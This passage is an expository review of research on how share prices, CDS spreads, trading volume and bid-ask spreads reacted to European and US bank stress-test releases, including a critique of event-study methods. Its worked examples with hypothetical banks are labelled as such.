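Petrella and Resti studied 96 tested and untested banks across the European Union. They estimated normal returns with the market model over 200 trading days and used event windows of three to five days. Gauer reports that the banks' average abnormal return around the release of the results was about 0.8 percent and not statistically significant. Petrella and Resti still concluded that investors had found the results relevant, because returns differed between banks in ways that matched the published figures.

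They set out to distinguish three hypotheses, which Bianchi explains in *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*, an account for Bocconi University. The "irrelevance" hypothesis is that the release contains nothing investors can use. The "zoom" hypothesis is that investors value the detailed data about the bank's present condition, such as its loans by country. The "stress" hypothesis is that they also value the simulation, the supervisor's estimate of how the bank would fare in a recession. If only the zoom hypothesis held, supervisors could publish the data and discuss the simulations privately with each bank.

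Petrella and Resti rejected the irrelevance hypothesis and found support for the other two. Abnormal returns were related to the detailed historical data and to measures of vulnerability in the downturn, including proxies for liquidity risk (the danger that a bank cannot renew its borrowing) and model risk (the danger that its risk models are wrong). Returns also varied with banks' holdings of government bonds, but this difference was no longer significant once the regression included the banks' other characteristics.

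The relationship with liquidity risk may instead reflect lenders growing nervous that week for unrelated reasons, in which case shares in banks that depended on short-term borrowing would have fallen most even without a stress test. Petrella and Resti's finding that the market could not anticipate the test results counts somewhat against this, because it suggests that investors did not already have the information. Alves and colleagues agree about the stock market but found that the market for credit default swaps (CDS) had partly anticipated the outcomes of the European tests. They also report some evidence of a "reverse" reaction in CDS prices at the release, which might mean that traders had overreacted beforehand and were correcting.

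Some of the news in the 2011 round also came out before the July results. The EBA announced the test in January, published the scenario and method on 18 March, and named the banks and the 5 percent threshold on 8 April. Petrella and Resti found that investors reacted to the announcements of the test and to the definition of capital. Cardinali and Nordmark, who finished their study before the results came out, found the March method release highly informative for both tested and untested banks. Borges, Mendes and Pereira (2019), in *The value of information*, found that announcements and methods carried much of the information in EU tests, while the results had little effect on the average bank. The average return in July therefore leaves out part of what investors learned from the round.

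### The same release with the opposite sign

In an International Monetary Fund study of US and EU-wide tests from 2009 to 2013, Candelon and Sy found a significantly negative reaction to the results of only one EU-wide test, the 2011 test.

Gauer attributes the conflict with Petrella and Resti to the model of normal returns. Candelon and Sy used the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which, unlike the market model, does not include a separate average drift for each stock. If bank shares had been lagging the market for months, further lagging would count as normal under the market model but as an abnormal loss under the CAPM. This explanation fits the direction of the conflict, but it requires a large lag. To turn a five-day gain of 0.8 percent into a loss, bank shares would have had to lag by more than 0.16 percentage points a day, or 32 points over a 200-day estimation period.

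The timing of the price moves matters at least as much. The EBA published its results after the close on Friday 15 July 2011, and Candelon and Sy used a window from two days before the event to two days after. Gauer's estimates make it possible to split such a window into the days before and after investors could see the results. The next table gives average abnormal returns in percent for about 50 tested banks, with the release Friday as day 0. The middle column is the five-day figure minus the three-day figure.

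| Round and model of normal returns | Days −2 to 0, before the results | Days +1 and +2, after the results | All five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, three-factor model | −0.93 | +3.47 | +2.54 |
| 2010, market model | −1.36 | +6.44 | +5.08 |
| 2011, three-factor model | −1.50 | +0.70 | −0.80 |
| 2011, market model | −1.41 | +0.70 | −0.71 |

In 2011 the whole loss came before the results were public. Over the next two trading days, starting on the Monday, the tested banks gained 0.7 percent on average, close to Petrella and Resti's figure. A researcher who started the window two days early would therefore conclude that the results hurt bank shares. Gauer's two models give almost the same result for 2011, but for 2010 the three-factor model roughly halves the gain. That model removes price moves shared by stocks with low prices relative to book value. Many bank stocks probably fit that description,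 so the model may have removed part of the reaction to the results.

The 2011 result also depends on the type of average. Over the five days and with the three-factor model, the mean return was −0.80 percent but the median was −1.59 percent, so a few banks with large gains must have pulled the mean up. The loss is statistically significant in a rank-based test but not in a test of the mean.

Gauer's t-tests probably overstate significance because they treat the banks as independent. If the abnormal returns of every pair of banks had a correlation of just 0.1, the t-statistic for the fall before the 2011 results would shrink from −2.65 to about −1.0. The same correlation would leave the five-day gain in 2010 significant under the market model but not under the three-factor model. The average for 2011 is too uncertain to show that the results either relieved or alarmed investors.

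Average returns can also rank the two rounds differently from a comparison between banks. Gauer fitted a straight line relating each bank's return after the release to the fall in its capital ratio under stress. The fall explained 24.5 percent of the variation in returns in 2011 but only 1.3 percent in 2010. By this measure, the 2011 figures helped investors tell banks apart even though bank shares hardly moved on average, whereas in 2010 the banks gained together. In the 2012 article on the first round, however, the data CEBS disclosed explain the banks' returns to a large extent. CEBS also disclosed loss figures, which may have mattered more to investors than the capital ratios did.

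### Six exercises and a claim about governance

Based on their comparison, Candelon and Sy suggest that the governance of a stress test can matter more to shareholders than technical features such as the minimum capital ratio or the amount of data disclosed.

The idea is plausible because investors might well care more about who will repair a weak bank, and with whose money, than about how much data a test discloses. In 2009, investors knew that the US Treasury stood ready to fill any capital gap. Gauer notes that Europe's first EU-wide test, later that year, had no common public backstop of that kind. In both 2010 and 2011, European authorities left the remedies for capital shortfalls to national supervisors.

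But the comparison covers six exercises: the US tests of 2009, 2012 and 2013, the EU-wide tests of 2010 and 2011, and the EBA's capital exercise of 2012. These differed in governance, data, thresholds, scenarios and market conditions. With only six observations and at least five possible explanations, almost any account of the differences in results will fit.

It is hard to isolate the effect of disclosure on average returns by comparing the 2010 and 2011 European tests, because other things changed too. The number of data points rose from 142 to over 3,000, but the threshold also moved from 6 percent of tier 1 capital to 5 percent of the narrower core tier 1, a new authority took charge, and the debt crisis deepened. Lower returns in 2011 would therefore not be enough to show that publishing more data frightens investors.

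Governance is not the most natural explanation for the contrast. National supervisors were responsible for the remedies in both rounds, and the EBA ran the second more openly than CEBS had run the first, announcing its timetable, scenario and method in advance. If investors reward good governance, returns should have been higher in 2011 than in 2010. Other factors could have lowered returns in 2011, but then those factors would explain the contrast.

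Six exercises are enough to show that disclosing a lot of data does not guarantee a positive market reaction. Showing that governance matters more than disclosure would require tests that differ in only one of the two.

### Less private advantage, more shared doubt

Ellahie studied two effects of the European tests besides share returns. One is information asymmetry, which is high when some investors know more than others. Dealers protect themselves against better-informed traders by widening the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they will sell and buy. Ellahie therefore measured asymmetry with the spreads on banks' shares and bonds, after removing the part that reflects ordinary trading costs.

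The other is information uncertainty, which is high when nobody can judge a bank's value well. Ellahie measured it with the volatility implied by stock option prices and with the ratio of the one-year CDS spread to the five-year spread. The ratio is based on a theoretical result that poor accounting information raises the price of short-term default insurance the most, because a bank whose true condition is unclear may already be close to default.

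Ellahie compared tested banks with similar untested firms to remove market-wide movements. If the average bid-ask spread rose from 50 to 55 basis points for tested banks and from 50 to 60 for the others, the estimated effect of the test would be −5 basis points, even though both spreads rose. The comparison firms came from three pools: untested EU banks, those banks plus Australian, Canadian and US banks, and EU companies outside banking. Ellahie paired each tested bank with a firm of similar size, profitability, leverage and growth, and also matched on capital and loan losses when that firm was a bank. Ellahie then repeated the estimates around randomly chosen dates to see how often chance alone would produce an effect of the same size.

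Asymmetry did not clearly change after the 2010 results. In the month after the 2011 results, spreads on the tested banks' bonds fell relative to the non-banks, by 11 percent for short-term bonds and 14 percent for long-term bonds. Share spreads also fell, but not significantly. Both measures of uncertainty rose significantly relative to two of the three comparison groups. In the three months after the results, insurance against the tested banks' default cost more per year for short contracts than for long ones, a common sign that investors fear trouble soon.

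The two findings are compatible. When the EBA put every bank's exposures online, hedge funds that had pieced together their own estimates lost some of their advantage. All investors could also see how much the banks depended on governments repaying their debts, and nobody knew whether the governments would.

Bischof and Daske (2013), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, found that bid-ask spreads on tested banks' shares generally rose after the 2011 test. Ellahie's significant declines were in bonds, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Bischof and Daske traced the whole increase to banks that did not commit to keep publishing their sovereign exposures. A single release may therefore improve liquidity less than the expectation of further releases does.

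### The crisis in the comparison

Ellahie could not determine whether uncertainty rose because the disclosures were imprecise or because the debt crisis was getting worse. Comparing the tested banks with matched firms does not resolve this, because Ellahie matched firms on many characteristics but not on government bond holdings, and sovereign risk was concentrated in the large tested banks. When the crisis worsened, the tested banks would have suffered more than their matched partners even if the EBA had published nothing.

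Earlier in the same round, when the EBA announced its test on 13 January 2011, the bid-ask spreads on tested banks' long-term bonds widened by about 29 percent relative to the comparison firms. But the rating agency Fitch took action against Greece the next day, which may explain part of the widening. It was much smaller when Ellahie left out banks from the countries at the center of the crisis.

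The July results had a similar problem. On 14 July, the day before the release, Standard & Poor's placed the US government's AAA rating under review, so a five-day window centered on the release includes that news. A one-month window after the release also includes the agency's downgrade of the US on 5 August.

Returns over longer windows reflect the crisis even more. Ellahie measured each bank's sovereign risk by multiplying its government bond holdings by the price of insuring them. Over the three months after the release, a bank at the 75th percentile of that measure lost 9.7 percentage points more on its shares than one at the 25th, and its CDS spread widened by 37 basis points more. Ellahie takes this as evidence that the exposure data were informative. But banks with risky bonds would have done badly in those months even without the release, as long as investors knew roughly which banks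 they were. The link with share returns was much weaker over one month, and Petrella and Resti found no separate effect of sovereign holdings in the days around the release.

The debt crisis is a less likely explanation for one of Ellahie's findings. Over the first four trading days, and again over the month, measured uncertainty fell more, or rose less, at banks with more sovereign risk than at banks with less. A worsening debt crisis should have had the opposite effect. The country-by-country figures seem to have helped most at the banks where investors had most reason to want them, although uncertainty at those banks may simply have started high and fallen back toward the average.

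### Disbelief, bad news or the crisis itself

If bank shares did fall around the 2011 results, that would not show that investors disbelieved the test, since they have no reason to trade on figures they dismiss. Disbelief lowers a price only if investors had hoped for something better, such as a severe test that would force weak banks to raise capital. A lenient test would then disappoint them whatever its results for any single bank. Such disappointment is also the most natural way poor governance could cause a loss, and if it did, the tested banks' shares would fall together once the results were out.

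If investors believed the results and took them as bad news, share prices would also fall after the release, but mostly at banks whose figures were worse than investors had expected. If the crisis caused the losses, they would occur at banks with risky government bonds, tested or not, whenever there was bad news from governments.

Gauer's estimates fit the crisis explanation best, since the average loss came before the release and a small gain followed. Leaks or nervousness about the coming results could also have lowered prices in those three days, so the timing doesn't rule out the test as a cause. But investors at large could not have been reacting to figures they had not yet seen.

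Differences in returns between banks suggest that investors believed at least some of the figures, because returns were related to the simulated outcomes as well as to the historical data. The analysts' comments suggest that they discounted the EBA's verdicts but used its data. The average return does not capture this mixed judgment. A bank's shares could fall even if it passed, because the spreadsheet showed more Italian or Greek debt than investors had assumed.

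Researchers could separate the crisis's effect on returns from the test's effect only by comparing the tested banks with large untested banks that held the same government bonds. Europe had very few such banks, because the 2011 test covered 65 percent of EU banking assets and the untested banks were mostly much smaller.

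## Later US rounds: measures that count good and bad news alike

After 2009, average returns around US stress-test releases were positive in some years and negative in others. Flannery and colleagues estimated that, relative to their normal returns, the tested banks' shares lost 2.2 percent in 2011 and gained 4.3 percent in 2012. The shares moved by less than 1 percent at each of the four releases in 2013 and 2014, and gained 2.0 and 1.6 percent at the two in 2015. When Sahin and colleagues corrected for clustering, none of the average reactions to these later results was significant at the 5 percent level.

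As with MacKinlay's earnings announcements, good and bad news can cancel out in these averages. Suppose one bank does better than expected and its shares gain 3 percent, while another does worse and its shares lose 3 percent. The average is zero, just as it would be if neither stock had moved. Similarly, Sahin and colleagues estimate that at the March 2013 CCAR release, Wells Fargo gained 3.4 percent and SunTrust lost 2.6 percent, but the average for all 17 banks was only 0.7 percent.

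### Four measures of news in either direction

Flannery and colleagues dropped the minus signs before averaging. For J banks, the absolute CAR is

|CAR| = (|CAR₁| + |CAR₂| + … + |CARⱼ|) / J

For Eastbridge and Westhaven, the average absolute CAR is 3 percent. The measure is never zero in practice, because share prices always move a little. If a stock's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent a day, its absolute CAR will average about 1.4 percent over three ordinary days. The study therefore compared the figure around each release with its average over an earlier period of 120 trading days. Absolute values are lopsided, with many small moves and a few very large ones, so the study used a rank test, which does not require returns to follow a bell curve.

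Trading volume is another sign of news, since people trade when they change their minds about a bank, whether for better or worse. For each bank, the study regressed the share of its stock that changed hands each day on the same figure for the whole market. Abnormal volume is the difference between the actual figure and the one the regression predicts, summed over three days. If 1 percent of a bank's shares would normally trade each day and 1.5 percent do, the difference is 0.5 percentage points a day, and the abnormal volume is 1.5 percentage points.

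For credit default swaps (CDS), the study took the percentage change in a bank's spread, subtracted the change predicted from an index of investment-grade companies, and again ignored the sign. It also tracked implied volatility, the size of future price swings implied by option prices. Here the study kept the sign, because either good or bad news should reduce uncertainty and so lower implied volatility, as company earnings reports usually do.

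### Nine releases from 2009 to 2015

The sample of tested banks grew from 17 to 23 over the nine releases, with a separate group of large untested banks for comparison. Abnormal returns were measured over three days using a three-factor model. All figures in the table are percentages. The absolute cumulative abnormal return (CAR) on normal days is in brackets, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

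| Release | Tested banks, average CAR | Tested banks, absolute CAR | Untested banks, absolute CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP 2009 | +3.33* | 9.38* (2.72) | 9.23* (3.73) |
| CCAR 2011 | −2.23* | 2.39* (1.62) | 1.55 (1.91) |
| CCAR 2012 | +4.29* | 4.29* (1.81) | 3.16* (1.81) |
| DFAST 2013 | +0.82 | 1.66* (1.22) | 1.38 (1.34) |
| CCAR 2013 | −0.32 | 1.45 (1.22) | 1.45 (1.34) |
| DFAST 2014 | −0.37 | 1.86* (1.03) | 1.20 (1.24) |
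| CCAR 2014 | −0.91* | 1.21 (1.03) | 1.62* (1.24) |
| DFAST 2015 | +2.04* | 2.13* (1.08) | 2.52* (1.22) |
| CCAR 2015 | +1.55* | 1.77* (1.08) | 0.80 (1.22) |
| All nine | +0.87* | 2.75* (1.52) | 2.38* (1.80) |
| All except 2009 | +0.60* | 2.04* (1.31) | 1.68* (1.48) |

The tested banks' absolute CAR was above normal at all nine releases and significantly so at seven. One of the seven is the 2009 SCAP, which counts only when the calmer months after the release serve as the benchmark. The untested banks' figure was above normal at six releases and significantly so at four. (The paper's text calls their 2.38 percent an excess over normal, but its table shows that this is the whole move. The excess is 0.58 points, compared with 1.23 for the tested banks.)

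Trading in the tested banks' shares was also heavier than normal at every release. Abnormal volume averaged 1.62 percent of their outstanding shares, or 0.71 percent when 2009 is excluded.

CDS spreads moved unusually only in 2009. At the other eight releases, the average move was 3.12 percent of the spread, compared with 3.10 percent on normal days. Flannery and colleagues suggest that investors thought the tests' severe recession was too unlikely for the results to change their view of default risk. Sahin and colleagues' data fit that explanation. In their sample of about ten banks, spreads fell by 11 basis points in 2012 and by 5 at CCAR 2013, then moved by less than 1 at each later release.

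Implied volatility fell significantly at three releases and rose at two. It fell by 1.7 percent on average, but only because of a 21 percent fall at CCAR 2011. Without that release, it rose by about 0.3 percent on average. The Federal Reserve published no results for individual banks in 2011, and implied volatility fell almost as much at untested banks. The release came a week after the earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, when fear was receding across the stock market, and the study did not adjust this measure for market-wide changes. As for the increases, Flannery and colleagues point out that an objection to a bank's planning process can make its future dividends harder to predict.

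### How much of the move belongs to the tested banks

An absolute CAR shows that prices moved, but not why. If bank stocks were 50 percent more volatile than usual in the week of a release, their absolute CAR would also be about 50 percent higher. The actual figure after 2009, 2.04 percent, is 56 percent higher than the 1.31 percent it is compared with.

The measure also combines news about single banks with news about all of them. If Eastbridge gains 5 percent and Westhaven 3, their absolute CAR is 4 percent, most of which is a gain they share. At CCAR 2012, the tested banks' average CAR and absolute CAR were both 4.29 percent, so good and bad news did not cancel out. Practically all the banks must have gained, including Citigroup and SunTrust, whose capital ratios had fallen below the required minimum in the stress scenario. Large untested banks gained 3.0 percent in the same three days,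 so most of the move could have come from news about banking in general. Cancellation was important in 2013 and 2014. At DFAST 2014, for example, the tested banks' average return was −0.37 percent but their absolute CAR was 1.86 percent.

The market reaction to DFAST 2015 may be partly due to a jobs report. The monthly US report released on 6 March, the first trading day after the stress-test results, was much stronger than economists had forecast. Strong employment makes higher interest rates more likely, and many banks earn more when rates rise. In Sahin and colleagues' sample, ten banks had gains significant at the 10 percent level, and nine of them were regional lenders, which tend to benefit most from higher rates. The untested banks also moved further above their normal level than the tested ones did. A three-day window cannot separate the effect of the jobs report from that of the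 stress test.

Comparing tested with untested banks removes some of this. Over all nine releases, the tested banks' absolute CAR was higher by 37 basis points, which is small but statistically significant. This gap understates the difference in one respect, because the untested banks' shares normally move more. After subtracting each group's normal level, the gap is 65 basis points. But that figure depends on the 2009 benchmark, and it shrinks to 14 basis points if the normal level is based on the months before the SCAP results.

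The eight later releases avoid that problem. Since banks' moves on the same day are related, a cautious test counts each release, not each bank, as one observation. The table implies that tested banks' moves exceeded normal by an average of 0.54 percentage points more than untested banks' moves did. The t-statistic is 2.6, slightly above the significance threshold of 2.4 for eight observations. The tested banks in the sample were worth $61 billion on average, so half a percent is about $0.3 billion per bank.

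Trading volume suggests that some of the news was about the tested banks. After 2009, abnormal volume averaged 0.71 percent of outstanding shares for the tested banks and 0.12 percent, which is not significant, for the untested banks. General news, such as a jobs report or a change in interest rates, should have led people to trade both groups.

These comparisons cannot rule out other news that affected only the largest banks. Heitz and Wheeler could better address this problem by studying banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, which published their own stress-test results on different days. A shock to all banks on a single day could not explain a reaction that recurs across many dates.

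### Larger reactions at riskier banks

If the releases contain news about how banks would survive a recession, that news should matter most at banks with thin capital or risky assets. Flannery and colleagues regressed each bank's absolute CAR and abnormal volume on measures of debt, risk and access to cash, allowing for differences between years. Among tested banks, a fall of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity at market prices to assets went with about half a percentage point more absolute CAR and half a point more abnormal volume. Banks that had lost more in 2007 and 2008 also reacted more, by 0.6 points of absolute CAR and 0.75 points of abnormal volume per standard deviation. The tier 1 ratio, which relies on accounting values, had no significant effect.

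The price result is less reliable than the volume result because its regression uses a bank's whole absolute CAR, not the excess over that bank's normal level, and shares in heavily indebted banks swing more on any day. The volume measure already allows for each bank's usual trading. When the study put debt, risk and access to cash into one regression, past losses remained strongly related to volume but only weakly to absolute CAR.

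Among untested banks, the absolute CAR was higher for those whose shares usually moved with the tested banks' shares, by about 2 points for each standard deviation of correlation. Having more than $30 billion in assets made a bank more likely to be tested in future but made no significant difference to its absolute CAR. Flannery and colleagues concluded that the releases contained news about the industry's condition and not only about how the Federal Reserve would treat banks. But shares that usually move with the tested banks' shares would also do so if something other than the stress test moved them, so the correlation does not show that the stress test was the cause.

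### A longer window and a weaker signal

*Finding Comfort in Stress Tests* (Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro, 2015), a set of conference slides, covered the same nine releases with a seven-day window and the 100 largest US bank holding companies. Absolute CAR averaged 3.75 percent for the tested banks and 3.24 percent for the untested banks, a significant difference. Most of the difference came from 2009, when the figures were 11.79 and 6.77 percent. Averaging the other eight releases gives nearly equal figures of 2.89 and 2.76 percent. At CCAR 2014 the tested banks moved significantly less than the untested ones.

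The slides do not compare these moves with normal days. Flannery and colleagues report that a 2015 version of the study found no significant absolute returns, and that abnormal volume was significant only in 2009 and 2012.

The longer window could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a stock's absolute CAR is 1.31 percent over three normal days and 2.04 percent over three days that include a release, as it was for the tested banks after 2009. If daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve, adding four days without news raises the two figures to about 2.0 and 2.5 percent. The release then adds 27 percent to the normal move instead of 56 percent, and a study with few releases could easily miss it. But a longer window also catches news that leaks early or that investors take several days to absorb.

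Fernandes and colleagues also found an average absolute CAR of 7.11 percent for banks that failed a test and 3.26 percent for banks that passed, a difference significant at the 10 percent level. The difference may partly reflect timing rather than a stronger reaction to failure, because ten of the 25 failures in the slides occurred in 2009, when nearly every bank's shares moved sharply. Comparing the two groups within each release would be fairer.

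The slides' findings on which banks react most only partly match those of Flannery and colleagues. When supervisors announced a test, prices reacted more at banks with more debt. When the results came out, however, prices and volume reacted less at the tested banks classed in the slides as more opaque, where a supervisor's findings ought to be most useful. Bid-ask spreads on the tested banks' shares fell relative to the untested banks' after the results, which suggests that better-informed traders had lost some of their advantage.

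### Market sensitivity after the results

Sahin and colleagues also studied what happened over the months after each release. They estimated whether a bank's beta, its sensitivity to the market, changed once the results were out. They then split beta into two parts:

beta = correlation with the market × (bank's volatility / market's volatility)

A bank with a correlation of 0.75 and twice the market's volatility has a beta of 1.5. If the correlation falls to 0.65 and relative volatility stays the same, beta falls to 1.3. Sahin and colleagues interpret a lower correlation as lower "systemic risk", meaning less danger that banks get into trouble together.

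They report in their abstract that betas fell after the results in nearly all years. For all tested banks together, the drop was significant at the 5 percent level only in 2013 (0.22) and 2015 (0.26), and at the 10 percent level in 2009 (0.23). The correlation with the market fell significantly in 2012 and, at the 10 percent level, in 2009.

These changes are weak evidence about stress tests. Many things besides a release can change a bank's beta over several months, and the study did not check whether untested banks' betas fell too. A lower correlation with the S&P 500 also does not necessarily mean that banks are less likely to fail together, because their shares could move less with other companies' shares while moving just as closely with one another.

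### Did the releases become less informative?

In 2015 Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala argued that US stress-test results had become predictable and so contained less and less news. Flannery and colleagues disagreed, because absolute CAR, abnormal volume and CDS moves had stopped shrinking. A 2016 post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, *Are Stress Tests Still Informative?*, covers the same nine releases and reports that the measures fell after 2012 and then stayed roughly level from 2013 to 2015.

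In the table, the tested banks' excess over normal was 6.66 points in 2009 and 2.48 in 2012. It then ranged from 0.18 to 1.05, with the two highest figures at DFAST 2014 and DFAST 2015. The excess therefore fell sharply after the crisis but showed no further decline in the later releases. Six releases in three years are too few to rule out a modest decline, particularly if the jobs report inflated the DFAST 2015 figure.

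An update in Flannery's 2019 paper extends the series by three years, to 2018. Anna Kovner, one of the original authors, found that absolute CAR was significantly high at one or both releases of every year's test, while the volume results were less consistent. The Brexit vote moved bank share prices around the 2016 releases, so a large absolute CAR that June is weak evidence about the stress test. The results for 2017 and 2018 are better evidence that the releases still contained news.

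Fernandes and colleagues take a middle position. *March Madness in Wall Street* (Fernandes, Igan and Pinheiro, 2015), the paper that followed their slides, finds that the stress tests provided important new information, especially in times of financial distress. The slides offer two reasons why tested banks reacted less in later rounds. Investors may have learned how the tests work, and supervisors may have had an incentive not to surprise them. Either could reduce the news in the results without eliminating it.

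Sahin and colleagues reported the same average share returns and CDS changes in both versions of their study but summarized the evidence differently. In the working paper, numbered in 2014 and revised in 2015 to include that year's tests, they reported "little evidence" that stress tests affected share returns in most years. In the abstract of the 2020 article, they wrote that the test results moved stock and credit markets. For the article, they added reactions for individual banks, a check against an index of bank stocks, and a significant fall in betas in 2015. They also put "systemic risk" in quotation marks to distinguish their correlation measure from more established ones. The returns for individual banks give some support to the stronger wording, but Sahin and colleagues still say in the body of the article that the test results moved markets only occasionally after 2009.

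## Studies that tie the price move to each bank's result

Economists' measures for the later US rounds show that bank shares moved more than usual around the releases, but they do not account for what the releases contained. Other studies compare each bank's price move with its published results. If investors used those results, shares in banks that did better than expected should have gained more than shares in banks that did worse than expected.

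### Why a graded reaction is stronger evidence

Suppose three banks get their results on the same evening. Eastbridge's stressed capital ratio is one percentage point higher than investors expected, Northfield's is as expected, and Westhaven's is one point lower. The table shows their returns on a night without other news and on a night when a strong jobs report adds one point to every bank's return.

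| Bank | Surprise (points of capital ratio) | Return without other news (%) | Return with the jobs report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbridge | +1 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Northfield | 0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Westhaven | −1 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

The jobs report raises the average return from zero to 1 percent, and someone studying only averages would attribute that gain to the stress test. The slope, the extra return for each point of capital ratio, is 0.3 in both columns. Other news can create a false slope only if it raises returns more for banks that did better in the test. For example, higher interest rates might help regional lenders that had also done well in the test. Such a coincidence is less likely than news that lifts bank shares in general.

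A link between each bank's result and its price move is also better evidence that investors believed the figures. If they had taken a release only as a sign that the government would protect the banks, the weakest banks should have gained the most, since they were most likely to need protection. Peristiani and colleagues' regression on expected capital gaps in 2009 also compared individual banks, but only nine of them had a gap. The later studies cover several releases and many more banks.

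### Separating resilience from dividends

Guerrieri and Modugno used the two-step US releases of 2013 to 2019 to separate two kinds of news. The DFAST results had no direct supervisory consequence, so the price reaction to them should mostly reflect how well a bank would survive a recession. Investors learned from the CCAR results whether the Federal Reserve would allow the bank's planned dividends and buybacks.

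For each of the two releases, they estimated a regression of this form:

price change = a + b × surprise + year effect + bank effect + controls

The year effect removes anything that moved all the banks equally on a release night, including a harsher or milder scenario than the year before. The bank effect removes each bank's usual reaction. The slope b therefore depends on whether a bank gained more when its surprise was better than other banks' that night and better than its own average.

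The DFAST surprise is the lowest tier 1 ratio in this year's DFAST minus the lowest in last year's CCAR. Using last year's CCAR instead of last year's DFAST holds payouts constant, because that CCAR used the payouts the bank was then planning and this year's DFAST assumes the bank repeats them. A change in the minimum therefore reflects the bank's capital, earnings and losses, not a new dividend plan. The CCAR surprise is this year's DFAST minimum minus this year's CCAR minimum, and it is larger for banks that plan to pay out more.

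Suppose Northfield's lowest ratio was 6.0 percent in last year's CCAR and is 7.0 percent in this year's DFAST. The DFAST surprise is +1.0 point. A week later, the lowest ratio in CCAR is 6.4 percent under the bank's new plan. The CCAR surprise is 0.6 points. On $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means the bank plans to pay out about $1.2 billion more than DFAST assumed.

The sample contains up to 25 banks with headquarters in the United States. Guerrieri and Modugno left out the US subsidiaries of foreign banks because only the parents' shares trade. They also dropped the 2016 DFAST release because of the Brexit vote. The year effect would have corrected for the vote only if every bank's shares had fallen equally, and banks with large London businesses probably had more to lose from Brexit than regional lenders did.

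The next table gives their main estimates. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 percent level.

| Release and news | Effect on the share price (percentage points) | Effect on the CDS spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAST: stressed minimum one point higher than in last year's CCAR | +0.22* | −0.41* |
| CCAR: stressed minimum one point lower than in DFAST, because of higher payouts | +0.04 | −0.27 |
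| CCAR: the Federal Reserve objects to the plan or does not approve it | −2.1* | +0.53 |

The DFAST estimates use 102 observations for shares and 93 for credit default swap (CDS) spreads. A higher stressed minimum could raise a bank's share price because investors think the bank is safer, or because they expect the Federal Reserve to allow larger dividends the following week. News about dividends alone should widen CDS spreads, since payouts leave creditors less protected. Spreads narrowed, so at least some of the news was about resilience. If investors drew both conclusions, the narrowing understates how much safer they thought the bank was.

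The estimates hardly change when the surprise is calculated from other capital ratios, including the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio and the leverage ratio, which does not weight assets by risk.

### What investors could already see

A bank reports its current capital ratio every quarter. If Northfield had sold new shares since last year's test, its stressed minimum would rise, but investors would already know why. Guerrieri and Modugno therefore controlled for each bank's starting ratio and the change in that ratio since the previous year's test.

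The coefficients on these controls suggest that share prices responded mainly to how much capital the supervisor projected a bank would lose, which outsiders could not look up. In the share regression, one extra point on the stressed minimum adds 0.217 percentage points to the return, one extra point on the starting ratio subtracts 0.236, and one extra point of growth in the starting ratio adds 0.078. If a bank's starting ratio and stressed minimum both rise by one point, the predicted effect is 0.217 − 0.236 + 0.078, or only 0.06 points. The pattern is less clear for CDS spreads, where the same sum is −0.23 basis points, a little over half of the main estimate.

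### How small the effects are

Northfield's shares are worth $24 billion, so a gain of 0.22 percent is about $52 million. The one-point rise in its stressed minimum means it would have $2 billion more capital at the low point of the imagined recession. Its market value therefore rises by less than 3 cents for each extra dollar of capital. That small a gain is reasonable if shareholders think such a recession is very unlikely, or if they had foreseen much of the improvement.

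The CDS effect is even smaller. A fall of 0.41 basis points makes it about $400 a year cheaper to insure $10 million of the bank's debt. A CDS spread is roughly the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that creditors would lose. If they would lose 60 percent, the yearly chance of default has dropped by about 1 in 15,000. The effect is statistically clear but would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to lend to the bank.

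Guerrieri and Modugno may have underestimated the effect because of how they had to measure spreads. The Federal Reserve usually published at 4:30 p.m., and their CDS data have one price a day, taken at 9 p.m. They compared the release day's price with the previous day's, so the change usually covers a full day of trading before the news and only four and a half hours after it. If dealers waited until the next morning to update their prices, the study missed those changes.

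The statistical significance of the DFAST estimates may be overstated, because they rest on six release nights and banks with similar businesses tend to move together on any one night. The share estimate remains significant when Guerrieri and Modugno allow for correlation between one bank's returns in different years, but this does not account for correlation between different banks on the same night. For example, the Labor Department published the March 2015 jobs report at 8:30 a.m., an hour before the stock market opened, so it fell within the overnight window. The year effect removes the average gain across banks that night but not the extra gain at regional lenders.

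### What an objection reveals

A CCAR objection lowered a bank's share price by about 2 percent, roughly ten times the effect of a one-point change in its DFAST minimum. A non-approval was usually milder than an objection and held payouts at earlier levels. BB&T's overnight return after its 2013 objection and Citigroup's after its 2014 objection were each at the 1st percentile of that bank's overnight returns over the previous six months.

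Guerrieri and Modugno conclude that CCAR mainly told investors about payouts, because objections moved share prices but had no significant effect on CDS spreads. The CDS evidence for this is weak because the estimated effect of an objection is imprecise. The estimate is +0.53 basis points, and its p-value implies a range from a fall of 0.9 basis points to a rise of 1.9. The estimate is also larger than the DFAST effect of a full point of stressed capital, so an objection may have moved spreads more than that did.

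Spreads might also move little even when an objection contains news about risk. A finding that the bank plans its capital badly should worry creditors, but blocking a dividend protects them by keeping money in the bank. Guerrieri and Modugno add that investors might expect the bank to raise new equity, which would also help creditors.

The size of the planned payouts had no clear effect on share prices at CCAR. If investors cared mainly about payouts, shares in the banks with the largest approved increases should have risen. But banks may have signaled their plans well in advance, leaving investors little to learn on the day. The Federal Reserve also showed each bank its CCAR results before publication and let it cut a plan that would have taken it below a required minimum, so some bad news never became an objection. The evidence that CCAR conveyed payout news therefore rests on a few objections,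 each of which was also a judgment on the bank's management.

The DFAST result is the more useful for judging disclosure because it shows creditors responding in the expected direction to a figure with no immediate consequence.

### Better results and higher returns in Europe

Georgescu, Gross and colleagues (2017), in *Do stress tests matter? Evidence from the 2014 and 2016 stress tests*, ran an event study of two European rounds. They found that the results contained new information and that share prices and CDS spreads tended to react more strongly at banks that did worse. The 2014 round was part of a comprehensive assessment before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervising large euro-area banks, and it included a review of banks' existing loans. A bank's shares may therefore have fallen in 2014 because of what supervisors found in those loans rather than how it fared in the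 test's hypothetical recession.

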